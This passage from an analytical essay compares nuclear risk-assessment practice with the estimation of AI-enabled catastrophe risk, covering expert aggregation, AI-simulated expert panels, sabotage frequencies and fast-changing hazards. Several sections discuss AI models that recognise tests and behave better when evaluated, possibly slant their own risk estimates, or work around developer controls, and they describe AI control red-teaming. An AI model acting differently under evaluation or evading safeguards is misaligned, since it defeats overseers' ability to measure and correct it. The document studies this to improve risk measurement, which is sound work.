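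The highest estimate contributes 99% of the arithmetic mean, so the other two experts barely affect it. A very low estimate can have a similarly large effect on the geometric mean. If the third expert changes her estimate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the geometric mean falls by a factor of 100, and if she answers zero, it becomes zero.

Whether to combine the experts' estimates with a geometric or an arithmetic mean depends on why the experts disagree. If they are all estimating the same thing with random errors, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean cancels out the errors. But if they hold three rival theories, each equally likely to be right, the expected frequency is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. Disagreement about AI catastrophes seems to come more from rival theories than from random errors, so a geometric mean would probably understate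 the expected number of catastrophes.

SaferAI combines experts in an equal mixture, in which each run of its Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that expert's answers. The mean of the results is the arithmetic mean of the experts' own totals, so it is sensitive to one high estimate. In the ransomware study, the mean of the human experts' results was above the 75th percentile of the distribution.

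Taking all the factors from one expert at a time also keeps each expert's view intact. Suppose one expert expects ten attempts a year and a 10% success rate, while another expects one attempt and a 1% rate. Their totals are 1 and 0.01 successful attacks a year, which average about 0.5. Averaging the attempts and the success rates first would give 5.5 × 0.055, or about 0.3, which matches neither expert's view.

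The NRC's pipe-break study, NUREG-1829, combined its experts' estimates using the geometric mean. A SSHAC Level 3 team weights theories instead of averaging experts' estimates. Given the three estimates above, the team would ask why the first expert's figure is 10,000 times higher than the third's. If the reason is that he expects AI to replace hands-on laboratory skill, the team can look at trials that tested this claim and represent the remaining uncertainty as a branch of the logic tree.

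*A novel multiple-expert protocol to manage uncertainty and subjective choices* (Selva, Argyroudis and colleagues, 2024) describes each side's objection to the other's approach. One objection is that separate answers don't show the theories behind the experts' numbers, and the other is that a strong personality or a big reputation can sway a group debate. The proposed protocol tries to avoid both problems. Experts discuss the evidence in moderated meetings but give their judgements independently and in writing, and a formula combines them. The team has tried it on a port exposed to several natural hazards and on a regional tsunami assessment.

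That compromise would suit AI panels, which have too little data to settle their competing theories. Whatever rule a study uses, it should publish each expert's answers so that readers can apply a different one. Lorenz and Fritz report that few studies do this.

### Few experts, and fewer independent ones

The NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents at five nuclear plants drew on several hundred experts. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. Participants in the workshop on AI risk modelling thought useful estimates require deep knowledge of both the threat and AI development, which very few people have. Some suggested using superforecasters instead, but nobody has shown that a good generalist can judge how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

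Nine experts may also provide much less information than nine independent opinions. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. A panel of a thousand would still be worth less than two.

Correlations of that size are plausible when everyone reads the same threat reports and benchmark results. SaferAI's nine experts also worked from the same baseline figures. They needed these to answer the same question, but any mistake in the figures would have affected all nine. One outside expert reviewed each baseline model after the team finished it, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored the reviewer. They suggest having several experts build their own models and then reach a consensus, which would cost more.

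Conflicts of interest further shrink the pool of experts. The people who know most about a new AI model often work for its developer, which benefits from a low estimate. Researchers whose funding depends on concern about AI may benefit from a high one. Excluding both groups would reduce these conflicts but leave the panel less knowledgeable.

Nuclear practice offers a better solution, which is to let people contribute knowledge without controlling the result. In a SSHAC study, a developer's engineer could present test data or argue for a theory without setting any weights. The peer review panel would also question how the team chose its experts. Selva and colleagues likewise require the project manager, whom the funder usually appoints, to be independent of both the scientific lead and the reviewers. Reviewers can expose a biased choice of experts, but they can't supply evidence that the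 whole field lacks. In AI, they would also come from the same small pool as the experts.

### Simulating the experts

Some researchers have tried to get around the shortage by using AI models to simulate experts. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months. In SaferAI's study, a single attack scenario required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round. The team therefore used its human panel for only one of nine scenarios and simulated the experts for the other eight.

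It instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five invented cybersecurity specialists. For each estimate, the model had to break a benchmark task into steps, judge how hard they were, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied and then give a final answer. The team used only one round of estimates because a second had made little difference in early trials. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

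Murray and colleagues also ran the simulation on the ransomware scenario, where they could compare it with the human panel. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies three such quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In practice, the human panel expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

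The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the human experts did. The human experts became more uncertain as the AI in the question became more capable, but the simulated experts showed no such pattern. Some simulated estimates even fell when the attackers had a better AI system.

Narrow ranges can distort the mean as well as the spread. SaferAI calculates the mean of a quantity as (a + 4m + b) / 6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the ends of the fitted range. With a most likely value of 10 and a range from 5 to 100, the mean is 24. If the most likely value stays at 10 but the range shrinks to between 5 and 20, the mean falls to 11. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by leading state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulation oddly implied that current AI reduces the risk, partly because its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical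 than those of the baseline.

SaferAI described earlier tests of its simulated experts in a blog post by Otter Quarks and colleagues (2025). According to Murray and colleagues, the simulated estimates resembled those of the more conservative human experts. Jackson and colleagues conclude from the same work that simulated estimates can be coherent and point in a plausible direction, but nobody has yet shown them to be accurate in absolute terms.

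### A test of simulated panels

Lorenz and Fritz have run the most thorough test so far. Their panels also have five invented specialists, but another AI model mediates by summarising the first answers anonymously before a second round. Since the quantities of interest have no known answers, the researchers set two conditions that any reliable estimator should meet. It should be accurate on similar questions that do have known answers, and it should improve with more relevant evidence.

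To test accuracy, the researchers took the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average score of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. On one benchmark, the models' errors were about three to four times larger when they were given no data, so they were not relying on memorized results alone.

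The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The estimates also changed with the evidence provided. On two benchmarks, the correlation was negative when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, and rose above 0.9 when they revealed both. Nearly all of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names. So the test mainly shows that an AI model can rank a known system against its rivals, which is very different from estimating how many criminals will adopt it.

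Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies with simulated panels, including SaferAI's ransomware study. The simulated panels came close to the humans on probabilities but again had trouble with quantities. Panelists estimated how many groups of attackers there would be, from a baseline of ten, if attackers had the most capable AI system. The median human answer was 30, compared with 27 for the GPT-5.1 panel and 175 for the Opus 4.1 panel. SaferAI's simulation had given lower estimates than humans, while the Opus 4.1 panel's estimate was nearly six times the human median, so no single correction would fix both. On melting ice sheets, both simulated panels gave about half the human median for 2050.

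One disagreement between the simulated and human panels came from unclear wording in the question. The briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, while the humans started from $550,000. In the Opus panel, the one simulated expert that had used the intended figure then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the mediator's summary showed that it was an outlier. Clearer wording removed most of the gap. Human Delphi panels can also persuade a correct minority to change its answer, but a simulated panel is cheap enough to run again, since all the experiments in the paper cost about $530 in AI usage.

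A simulated panel also provides far fewer independent opinions than its number of experts suggests. In the ransomware study, different specialists played by the same AI model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after mediation. The same specialist played by two different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after mediation. If five simulated experts' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the panel provides about as much information as 1.1 independent experts.

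### Can AI estimate its own risks?

Jackson and colleagues raise the objection that this approach is circular, because the systems that produce the estimates have the same architecture as the systems under assessment. For example, SaferAI's study used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one benchmark to represent the best current AI, and used the same model to estimate how much such an AI would help attackers. AI models also ranked the tasks in the study's other benchmark by difficulty. If a model wrongly estimates what similar systems can do, that error could enter the calculation at several points.

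More troublingly, a capable model might recognise a risk assessment and slant its answers. Neither study offers evidence that this happened, but their tests weren't designed to detect it. A model could estimate benchmark scores honestly and still understate the danger when asked about catastrophic risks.

Jackson and colleagues don't think this rules out simulated experts, since human ones are so scarce. They call for stricter validation, a mix of methods, and human oversight. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between AI models, and the spread in the first round, as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. It would also make sense to use models from several developers and exclude the developer whose system is being assessed. Even then, models trained on much the same text may share mistakes.

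Human reviewers need to see more than the written justifications. In the ransom case, the Opus panel's justifications did not include the multiplication that had lowered its estimates. The researchers found it only in the model's longer reasoning traces, which an outside reviewer may not be able to see.

The most useful safeguard is probably to put a sample of the same questions to human experts every time. SaferAI did this for one scenario in nine and would not have found the tenfold gap otherwise.

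## Can a frequency be estimated when the hazard is an adversary?

Nuclear regulators ask experts how often pipes will break and how hard the ground will shake, but they don't ask how often saboteurs will attack. The NRC instead describes an attacker, requires plants to be able to defeat that attacker, and stages mock attacks to check that they can. It calls the description the design basis threat.

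The current rule, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), lists what the attackers can do but gives no frequency. They have military skills, are willing to die, and know which equipment to destroy. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, and an insider may let them in or disable the alarms. They may come in one group or several, by land or water, with a vehicle bomb. The list also includes a cyberattack. The NRC keeps the details, such as specific weapons, in restricted documents.

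### Why the NRC gives no frequency for sabotage

In 2002 the state of Utah wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study what would happen if terrorists crashed an airliner into a proposed store for spent nuclear fuel. The NRC refused. Its order, *Private Fuel Storage L.L.C* (2002), holds that the likelihood of an attack on a particular facility "is not quantifiable" by any existing method. A region's geology and weather records help to predict earthquakes and storms, but the NRC knew of nothing comparable for terrorism.

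The order nevertheless includes a guess that the probability is "actually minuscule", because airlines had tightened security and the site was in a remote desert. Those facts may show that terrorists would prefer other targets, but they don't give the frequency of attacks on any target.

Utah had suggested assuming an attack and working out the consequences. The NRC rejected this as worst-case analysis, which has no end because someone can always imagine a worse case. Courts have disagreed about whether environmental law allows the NRC to leave attacks out of its reviews. In 1989 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the risk assessment techniques of the time could not meaningfully measure sabotage risk, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the NRC in 2006 in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*, a case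 about another fuel store. The Third Circuit sided with the NRC again three years later, and Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes the resulting split.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave further reasons when it revised its design basis threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Design Basis Threat* (2007) says there is "no theoretical limit" to the attacks people can conceive, so NRC staff consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies review the result.

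The NRC does use statistics about attackers. To decide how many people the mock force should have, it analysed the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones. Group size depends on what counts as one attack. Several members of the public wanted plants to be ready for 19 attackers, the number on September 11. One official report described that day as four separate hijackings, or about five people per attack, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. Because the data cover only attacks that took place, they can help estimate how large an attack might be, but not how often one will happen.

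The NRC also caps the threat at the largest attacking force that private security guards can reasonably be expected to defeat. Private guards can't legally use the most powerful weapons, so the NRC leaves active defence against air attack to the military and other federal agencies. It does require plants to prepare for the fires and explosions that an aircraft crash would cause.

An AI developer should be wary of copying this limit, because a company that defined its attacker as the strongest one it could stop would always pass its own test. The nuclear rule is defensible only because public agencies take responsibility for stronger attackers, and it isn't clear who would do that for an AI model.

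### One attempt at a number

The NRC once paid for estimates of sabotage frequency. In *A Ranking of Sabotage/Tampering Avoidance Technology Alternatives* (1986), Andrews, Tabatabai and colleagues compared 25 ways to make plants harder to sabotage. They could not use the design basis threat because it had no frequencies, so they combined records of past sabotage and tampering with existing PRAs.

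Andrews and colleagues estimated that sabotage combined with damage to safety equipment would melt a reactor's core about once in 5,000 years of operation, a rate twice the NRC's later benchmark for core damage from all causes. They based the estimate on a single act at a test reactor and warned against treating it as a measure of the absolute risk. Later experience can't show whether the estimate was right, because even if it were, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a 45% chance of having no such meltdown in 40 years.

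The study was meant to rank the improvements. Two extra cooling pumps in bunkers ranked first, with an estimated benefit about ten times that of requiring staff to work in pairs and fifty times that of cameras in vital areas. Insiders had caused most of the recorded damage, so stronger fences would have done little to prevent it.

Analysts can estimate the frequency of attacks with more confidence when attacks are common. Jackson and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as the most mature method for quantifying cyber risk, and one of its main inputs is how often threats occur. A company that receives thousands of phishing emails a month can count them, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts to start a pandemic with help from AI.

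### The bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried to estimate the risk of rare attacks. According to the National Research Council, it completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006, in response to a presidential directive. Much like a reactor PRA, the assessment used an event tree. It represented the terrorists' decisions, such as which pathogen to use and which target to attack, as branches of the tree, and experts supplied the probabilities.

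The department asked the National Research Council to review the work. The review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and needlessly complicated models with far more detail than the data could support. Better analysts could have fixed those problems without changing the method. The deeper objection was that the model didn't treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who choose their actions in response to what the defender does. The reviewers advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected it.

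Staff at the Department of Homeland Security (2008) responded to a draft of the review with their own technical review. After the final version was released, the department promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, leaving itself to judge which ones qualified.

Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox took the objection further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Attackers act on their own information, which may be very different from what the defender's experts know, and they can change their plans when they see what the defender protects. The probability of an attack therefore depends partly on the defence, so an analyst who assumes a fixed probability and uses it to choose a defence may choose badly.

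### What happens when the attacker switches targets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack on target A does 10 units of harm and that attacks on it succeed 20% of the time. Target B is less valuable but easier, with 3 units of harm and a 50% success rate. Experts expect 90% of attacks to be on A. The expected harm per attack is

0.9 × (0.2 × 10) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 3) = 1.95

The defender now strengthens A, so that only 5% of attacks on it succeed. If the analyst keeps the experts' 90%, the expected harm falls to

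0.9 × (0.05 × 10) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 3) = 0.60

That is a cut of 69% if the attackers choose their targets as before. But an attack on A now does 0.5 units of harm on average, against 1.5 for an attack on B. If all the attackers notice and switch to B, the expected harm is 1.5 units and the cut is 23%.

The ranking of safeguards can be wrong as well as the total, even though rankings usually stay correct when the absolute numbers are wrong. An analyst who keeps the 90% fixed would find that target A still accounts for 0.45 of the remaining 0.60, and would recommend strengthening it further. That would achieve nothing against attackers who have moved to B, whereas halving the success rate at B would cut the expected harm from 1.5 to 0.75.

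In AI, target A might be a leading company's model, and target B might be a less capable model that anyone can download and run without safeguards. A developer that measures only attacks on its own model would report the 69%.

Switching doesn't always cancel so much of the benefit. Some attackers may give up when their preferred target becomes too hard. Others may lack the skills to attack B, or may not know that A has become harder. If a third of attackers give up, the total harm falls to two-thirds of 1.5, or 1.0, a cut of about half.

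Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities for terrorism in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argue that an attack probability expresses the defender's uncertainty about what terrorists will do, and can be useful even though terrorists make choices. They doubt that any single method is enough, and see a place for event trees alongside decision analysis and game theory.

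Their approach can handle the example if the analyst asks a better question. Experts would estimate the share of attacks on A twice, once with the present defences and once with the stronger ones. If the second share is *q*, the expected harm after strengthening A is

0.5*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*) = 1.5 − *q*

If the experts think 30% of attackers would stay with A, the expected harm falls by 38%, to 1.2. This addresses the complaint about fixed probabilities, but the experts now have to predict how attackers would respond to a defence that nobody has built. Even if they can't do that, the 1.95 could still describe today's risk fairly. Brown and Cox's criticism matters most when someone uses the same estimate to compare defences.

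### When the AI system is the adversary

A terrorist who uses an AI model may change targets, but he can't change how the model scores in a developer's tests. Those scores are less reliable evidence when the hazard is the AI system itself, for example if it works around its developer's controls to pursue its own goal, because it may behave differently when it is being tested. Jackson and colleagues note that existing cybersecurity frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and don't account for AI systems that act as attackers.

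Developers and outside evaluators have reported that some recent models can recognise a test, and that some behave better when they do. Training may have rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests, so the better behaviour needn't involve a plan to deceive anyone.

If a model can recognise tests, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 1% of real tasks but never in a test that it recognises, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 3,000 test tasks, it fails to recognise about 300 and takes the forbidden action in about three of those, so the measured rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate. Running 30,000 test tasks would still give a rate of about 0.1%, but with a narrower margin of error, which would make analysts more confident in the wrong figure.

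Experts could correct the failure rate measured in tests if they knew what share of the tests the model recognises. If the model never fails a test it recognises, they would double the rate when that share is 50% and multiply it by 100 when it is 99%. But a model may recognise a test without leaving any visible sign, so the share is very uncertain.

Clean test results also stop being informative after a while. Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that a model is safe, a 10% chance that it is unsafe in a way tests will reveal, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe only outside tests. Passing thorough tests rules out the second possibility, so the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 20% to 11%. More tests of the same kind can't lower it further, because a model that is unsafe only outside tests would pass them just as a safe one would.

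Asking more experts won't help if they all rely on these tests, and scoring them could make the estimates worse. If experts are scored on how well they predict evaluation results, the scores favour those who are good at predicting behaviour under test. Records of real use are better evidence, but they become available only after the developer has started using or released the system. They also provide little evidence about behaviour that appears only in situations that have not yet arisen.

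### Working without a reliable attack frequency

Analysts can avoid estimating the number of attacks by instead estimating what happens once someone attempts one. Murray and colleagues found that their cybersecurity experts disagreed far more about how AI would change quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about how it would change the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, but specialists also tend to know more about the steps of an attack than about how many people will attempt them.

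An estimate of the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe can still narrow the decision. If that chance is one in 1,000, and a regulator's limit is one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the system complies only if there is at most one attempt every ten years on average. The regulator then need only ask intelligence agencies whether attempts will be more frequent than that, though they may not be able to answer.

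The chance of success per attempt can also mislead, because it depends on who makes the attempts. Suppose amateurs make eight attempts a year with a 1% chance of success each, and experts make two with a 20% chance each. On average, 0.48 attacks a year succeed, or 4.8% of attempts. If a new safeguard deters all the amateurs, the success rate rises to 20%, even though the average number of successful attacks falls to 0.40 a year.

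A game model also calculates the attacker's choice, on the assumption that the attacker picks the most rewarding target given the defences and that the defender plans for this. In the earlier example, the defender would do better to spread the effort across both targets. Reducing the success rate to 10% at A and to one-third at B brings each target down to 1.0 units of harm, so the attacker gains nothing by switching.

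Experts have to supply the model with assumptions about what attackers want and what they know. An attacker seeking publicity may prefer a famous target despite poor odds of success. If attackers haven't noticed that A is stronger, they keep attacking it and do 0.5 units of harm per attempt, a third of what they would do at B. The model also doesn't predict how many attackers there will be. If the attacker is an AI system, nobody yet knows how to state its goals with any confidence, and it may not have stable goals.

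Analysts can also add the defender's responses to a Bayesian network. Suppose each attempt to get dangerous help from a model has a 2% chance of success. An attacker who makes ten attempts before the developer closes the account succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If the developer reacts after three attempts, the probability is 6%. A node for the developer's response speed captures this difference, and developers can estimate that speed from past cases. The attacker's next move is much harder to estimate. He may open another account, switch to a competitor's model or stop, and each needs its own probability. The network also can't include a target that none of its builders thought of.

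Red teams avoid some of this guesswork because the testers can adapt, unlike an event tree with fixed branches. In the NRC's force-on-force exercises, the mock attackers study a plant's defences and decide whether to concentrate in one group or split up. The testers' independence also matters. The NRC acknowledged in 2007 that the company managing the mock attackers also guarded many of the plants, which could look like a conflict of interest. The NRC designed and judged the exercises itself, and barred the mock attackers from taking part at their home sites.

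Even if a defence holds in 20 independent exercises, the chance that it fails against the same kind of attack could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. The exercises measure only how the defence performs once an attack has begun. An AI red team may also have less time, money or skill than the attackers it represents.

When the AI system may be the adversary, testers can assume that it is hostile, much as the NRC assumes an attacker. In an approach called AI control, a red team or a second AI model imitates a system trying to get past its safeguards, and the developer checks whether the safeguards stop it. The test doesn't rely on the system behaving honestly, but the red team must be at least as capable as the system it imitates, which gets harder to ensure as systems improve. Like the design basis threat, this approach doesn't estimate how often the system would try.

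## Can an estimate hold when the hazard keeps changing?

An estimate of how often attackers succeed could go out of date even if they never reacted to a defence. A constant yearly frequency assumes a stationary process, in which events are equally likely in any two periods of the same length. Large earthquakes come fairly close to this. The plate movements that cause them change over millions of years, so geologists can add traces of prehistoric earthquakes to a few centuries of written records. If a fault has not ruptured in 10,000 years, its rate is probably below about one rupture in 3,300 years, because a higher rate would leave less than a 5% chance of going that long without one.

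AI has no comparable record. Data from before capable AI existed can show how often people carried out attacks without it, but are of little help in estimating how often people will succeed with it.

### A clean record when the rate is growing

Suppose the rate of successful AI-aided attacks has doubled every *d* years and now stands at *r* a year. At a time *t* years ago it was r × 2^(−t/d). Adding this up over all past time gives the expected number of attacks so far:

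∫₀^∞ r × 2^(−t/d) dt = r × d / ln 2

If the hazard doubles every *d* years and today's rate is *r*, the expected number of events in the record, however long it is, is no more than a constant rate of *r* would produce in *d* / ln 2 years.

If *d* is four months, or a third of a year, the whole past counts as 0.48 years. The chance of a record with no attacks is then e^(−0.48r), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 6, so such a record rules out only rates above about six a year. If the rate were constant, five years without attacks would rule out rates above 0.6 a year.

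Waiting helps less than it would with earthquakes. After another year without an event, the upper limit on the current rate is again about six a year. The limit on the rate twelve months earlier has fallen to about 0.8 a year, but by the time analysts learn that the hazard was small, it has grown eightfold.

Four months is only an illustration, but it is close to some measured doubling times for AI capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for cyber tasks that systems complete 80% of the time.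 METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, a level the best systems have already reached.

Risk does not necessarily grow at the same pace as AI capabilities. Doubling the time a system can work alone doesn't double the number of people who want to release a virus, and in Active Site's trial, AI models from mid-2025 did not measurably help novices in the laboratory. If the rate of attacks doubled every two years, the upper limit from a clean record would be about one a year. Risk could also stay flat for years and then jump if AI removed the last obstacle stopping most attackers.

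### Forecasting people for 10,000 years

Nuclear analysts have faced a hazard that depends on how society changes. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) stores radioactive waste from American defence programmes in a salt bed 655 metres below New Mexico. The rules required analysts to assess possible releases over 10,000 years. Calculations suggested that the undisturbed repository would hold its waste for 50,000 years, so the main danger was people digging or drilling into it without knowing what was there.

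*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how Sandia National Laboratories asked 16 experts in the physical, social and political sciences about such intrusion. An outside committee chose the experts and formed four teams, mostly of people who lived near one another. Sandia showed them the site and trained them in probability. Over the next two months, each expert spent about two weeks developing possible futures. Specialists then elicited the experts' probabilities.

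Each team built its own model. The Washington A team considered four futures: continued growth, a radical increase in resource use, a collapse through war or political upheaval, and a steady state with extensive recycling. On average, its members put the chance of intrusion at 85% if resource use soared and 10% in the steady state.

The teams' estimates for drilling and similar searches for resources differed twentyfold:

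| Team | First few centuries | Rest of the 10,000 years | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.7% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Southwest | 1.0% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Washington A | 8.9% | 12.4% | 20.2% |
| Washington B | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

Some of the gap arose because the teams counted different activities, so Hora and colleagues did not combine the results. The teams also disagreed about when the danger would come. Two expected drilling for resources to end within 300 to 500 years, while the other two put most of the risk later. Experts within the same team disagreed too. Three Boston experts gave rates for waste-injection wells that implied 1%, 29% and 82% chances of intrusion.

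The estimates depended heavily on how long the experts thought institutions would last. In the growth future, three members of Washington A thought the chance that anyone still controlled the site would halve every 25 years, which leaves less than 1% after 200 years. The fourth put that chance at 90%. He estimated the chance of intrusion at 7% when asked directly, but his answers about the separate futures implied 70%, because he had assumed working controls only for the direct estimate.

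The calculations were also fragile. For Washington B, the probability that the government fails to protect the site is apparently 0.2 in some lines and 0.8 in others, which changes the expected number of boreholes about fourfold. Hora and colleagues call the findings speculative and suggest that the descriptions of possible intrusions may be more valuable than the numbers.

Some of the qualitative advice conflicted too. Two of the four teams recommended considering no markers, because a monument might attract people to the site. A later panel, described in *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion*, made marking the site its first principle.

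### From forecasts to prescribed scenarios

*A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* explains how analysts combined judgements about future societies, the survival of markers and their power to deter into an intrusion rate that changes over time. The regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), made little use of such forecasts. The Department of Energy asked to ignore intrusion for the first 700 years, arguing that site controls and markers would prevent it, but the EPA refused. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014 for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), one reason was that the department had relied on a three-person peer review instead of a formal elicitation with at least five experts. The EPA also noted that neither of the earlier panels had assessed the marker design in the application,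 so their results might not be directly relevant. Similarly, an AI panel's estimate of the risk from a generic "advanced system" could be of little help to a regulator deciding about a particular product.

The National Research Council went further in *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995). It found no scientific basis for predicting the probability of human intrusion over such long periods, and recommended assuming an intrusion and calculating how well the repository would withstand it. The EPA's rule for Yucca Mountain followed this approach. It describes a single borehole, drilled in search of groundwater, that passes through a waste package and reaches the water table. The applicant calculates the resulting radiation dose without estimating how likely the drilling is.

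At WIPP, regulators still used a drilling frequency but set it by rule. The EPA's 1996 criteria base future drilling on the rate in the surrounding region over the previous 100 years. *Modeling of Human Intrusion Scenarios at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, by Gross, Hansen and colleagues, describes the resulting scenario, in which an exploratory borehole accidentally penetrates the repository. An earlier version of the standard had set a ceiling of 30 boreholes per square kilometre (about 78 per square mile) over 10,000 years, while two of the expert teams had expected less than one per square mile.

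A prescribed rate gives every applicant the same public assumption and stops them from choosing a forecast that suits them, though it isn't necessarily more accurate than an expert's rate. An AI regulator could prescribe a standard attacker, much as the NRC does with its design basis threat, but would have to keep rewriting the scenario as systems improve.

### Scores instead of dates

SaferAI tries to avoid forecasting the pace of AI progress. Murray and colleagues asked experts what attackers could do with an AI system that achieves a given benchmark score, rather than in a given year. When a new system appears, analysts can test it and look up the estimate for its score. Experts can agree on that estimate even if they disagree about when AI will reach the score.

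Tying the estimate to the AI system's score solves part of the problem, but the risk also depends on who uses the system and how well potential victims defend themselves. Suppose that when the experts answered, an attack using a system that scored 60% had a 30% chance of success. If companies then use AI to find and repair their weaknesses, the chance at that score might be 15% a year later. If criminals take a year to learn to use a new system, the number of attacks could rise while the score stays the same.

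Jackson and colleagues similarly criticise most current risk models for assuming a fixed level of defence, when both attack and defence change from month to month. Adding these changes to a model requires many more estimates. Analysts can instead keep the model simple and replace it often, but participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the field has enough money and people to do that.

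As attackers adopt AI for ordinary work, it also becomes harder to observe what they would have achieved without it. Jackson and colleagues conclude that measuring AI's uplift may eventually require recruiting participants and giving only some of them AI.

### When a benchmark runs out

SaferAI used two benchmarks as key risk indicators. Cybench consists of tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies have paid rewards. Murray and colleagues estimated risk for the best AI at the time of their experiments and for a "saturated" case, in which AI reliably completes every task in both benchmarks. Seven of the nine attack models showed uplift in the first case, and estimated risk was significantly higher still in the second.

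Cybench has probably reached saturation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gives a success rate of about 100%, counting a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. That doesn't prove the system was reliable on a single attempt, but developers have released stronger systems since. For factors that depend on Cybench, the saturated case is now the better description. It is less clear how well current systems perform on BountyBench.

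Once systems complete every task, the benchmark can no longer measure progress. Two systems could both score 100% and receive the same risk estimate, even if the second can break into networks that the first cannot. Analysts must also then rely on the estimates for the hardest tasks, which they should trust least because SaferAI's human experts disagreed more about uplift as the tasks became harder. A replacement benchmark needs harder tasks and new expert estimates, because the existing estimates don't show what a score of 40% on the new benchmark implies about attacks.

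If the saturated case describes the present, analysts should be able to compare it with actual losses. SaferAI's models are unusually suited to this because they estimate economic damage per year, and cybercrime is common enough to leave records. But the available data are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates differ widely between sources. Incident records often omit the tools that attackers used, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. The FBI's total of nearly $21 billion for 2025 covers many kinds of cyber-enabled crime, so analysts can't use it to test a model of one kind of ransomware attack.

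Such data could still expose a large error. Suppose a model predicts annual losses of $100 million at baseline and $500 million with saturated AI, and reported losses may be wrong by a factor of two either way. Reported losses of $120 million would count strongly against the $500 million prediction. If the model predicted only $150 million with saturated AI, the same report would be too imprecise to test the prediction. Even a clear mismatch wouldn't show the cause, because attackers might have been slow to adopt AI or defenders quick to respond. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

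### How nuclear estimates stay current

Reactors change too, although slowly. The owner of a living PRA revises it as the plant's equipment, procedures and failure records change, so that it describes the current plant. If the owner replaces a pump, analysts update the pump's failure rate in the PRA and recalculate every accident sequence that includes the pump. For newer reactors with combined construction and operating licences, the NRC also requires owners to upgrade the whole PRA every four years.

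Earthquake studies last longer. The Department of Energy requires a review at least every ten years for its nuclear facilities. After the quick Level 1 study that the NRC guidelines recommend, analysts make six checks. They check whether the data or methods have changed, and whether the new ones would change the model's inputs, the mean hazard or the technical reasoning behind it. They also compare the new result with the plant's design and with its safety targets. A study may need updating even if its final number has barely changed, because the reasoning behind that number may no longer be defensible. Under the guidelines, experts decide how large a change must be to justify an update.

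A ten-year interval makes sense only for a hazard that stays nearly constant. A risk that doubled every four months would grow about a billionfold in ten years. No real risk could grow that fast for so long, but an estimate could be badly wrong within the first year. New AI systems can also appear in quick succession. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 5.

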